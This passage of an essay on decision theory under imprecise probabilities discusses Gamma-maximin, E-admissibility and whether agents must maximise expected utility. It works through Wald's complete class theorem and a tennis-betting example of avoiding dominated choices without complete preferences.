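An agent using Gamma-maximin picks the bet on red from menu 1 and the bet on black or yellow from menu 2. If each menu has a probability of one half, these picks have an expected payoff of 5 whatever the colour, while the other two options would give 6. So if the agent used Gamma-maximin to choose a strategy covering both menus, it would reject the picks it makes from each menu separately.

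Pettigrew and colleagues don't call E-admissibility self-undermining in the strong sense, because it always permits some of its own strategies, namely those that use one prior throughout. The agent has to pick as if it had just one prior, but they don't conclude that it must have just one. It may still find two options incomparable, which no agent with a single prior would do. They add that one may doubt that coordinating choices across menus has any value when the agent will face only one of them.

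The argument is still harder to dismiss than Elga's. The agent makes a single decision, so we can't defend it by saying that its earlier and later selves chose separately. The criticism also follows from the agent's own rule. But the argument applies only if the agent can consider the possible menus in advance. It doesn't apply to someone who meets two unexpected decisions and uses a different prior for each, because that person hasn't chosen a strategy.

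### Must an agent maximise expected utility?

People on online forums about rationality and AI safety have argued for years about whether theorems of this kind show that agents must maximise expected utility. Some writers use them to predict that advanced AI systems will do so, on the grounds that agents that don't could be exploited.

Demski thinks Wald's complete class theorem gives a better reason than Dutch books do, because one can use the theorem to help an agent rather than exploit it. Suppose the options are (2, 2), (1, 10) and (10, 1), and an agent is inclined to take (2, 2). Neither other option is better in both states, but choosing between them with a fair coin is worth 5.5 on average in either state. The agent can see that this is an improvement without imagining a bookmaker. If it makes every improvement of this kind, it ends up with a plan that is best under some prior.

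Critics reply that none of the usual theorems shows that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility risks a dominated result. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem starts from axioms about preferences and doesn't mention dominance. Dutch book theorems restrict an agent's probabilities but not its preferences in general. The complete class theorem, the critics say, assumes that preferences are complete, meaning that the agent either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them. This last objection is weaker when the utilities are known, because the theorem then requires the agent to compare payoffs within each state, but not to have already ranked options that do better in different states.

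More importantly, the critics argue that an agent can avoid dominated results without complete preferences. Suppose the tennis bettor, who gives player 2 a probability between 0.25 and 0.75, holds the bet f = (0, 1) with a bonus of 0.05 in each state. The bettor may exchange it for g = (1, 0), and may then exchange g for f without the bonus. After both exchanges, the bettor has lost 0.05 for certain. The critics recommend never taking an option that is worse than one already turned down, and a bettor who follows this policy would refuse the second exchange and keep g.

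This policy never requires an agent to choose against its preferences, as long as those preferences are transitive and the agent can foresee its choices. Suppose the agent turned down x, and the policy now forbids y because y is worse than x. If the only alternative, z, were worse than y, then by transitivity z would also be worse than x. An agent that foresaw having to choose between two options worse than x wouldn't have turned x down.

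Demski and the critics can both be right, because a plan is a set of picks, and an agent may also find options acceptable that it doesn't pick. The bettor who keeps g has picked g over f with the bonus and over f without the bonus. Any prior that gives player 2 a probability of at most 0.475 explains both picks, as we would expect from the complete class theorem. But the bettor would also have accepted f in either decision, and no single prior can explain why both options were acceptable in both decisions.
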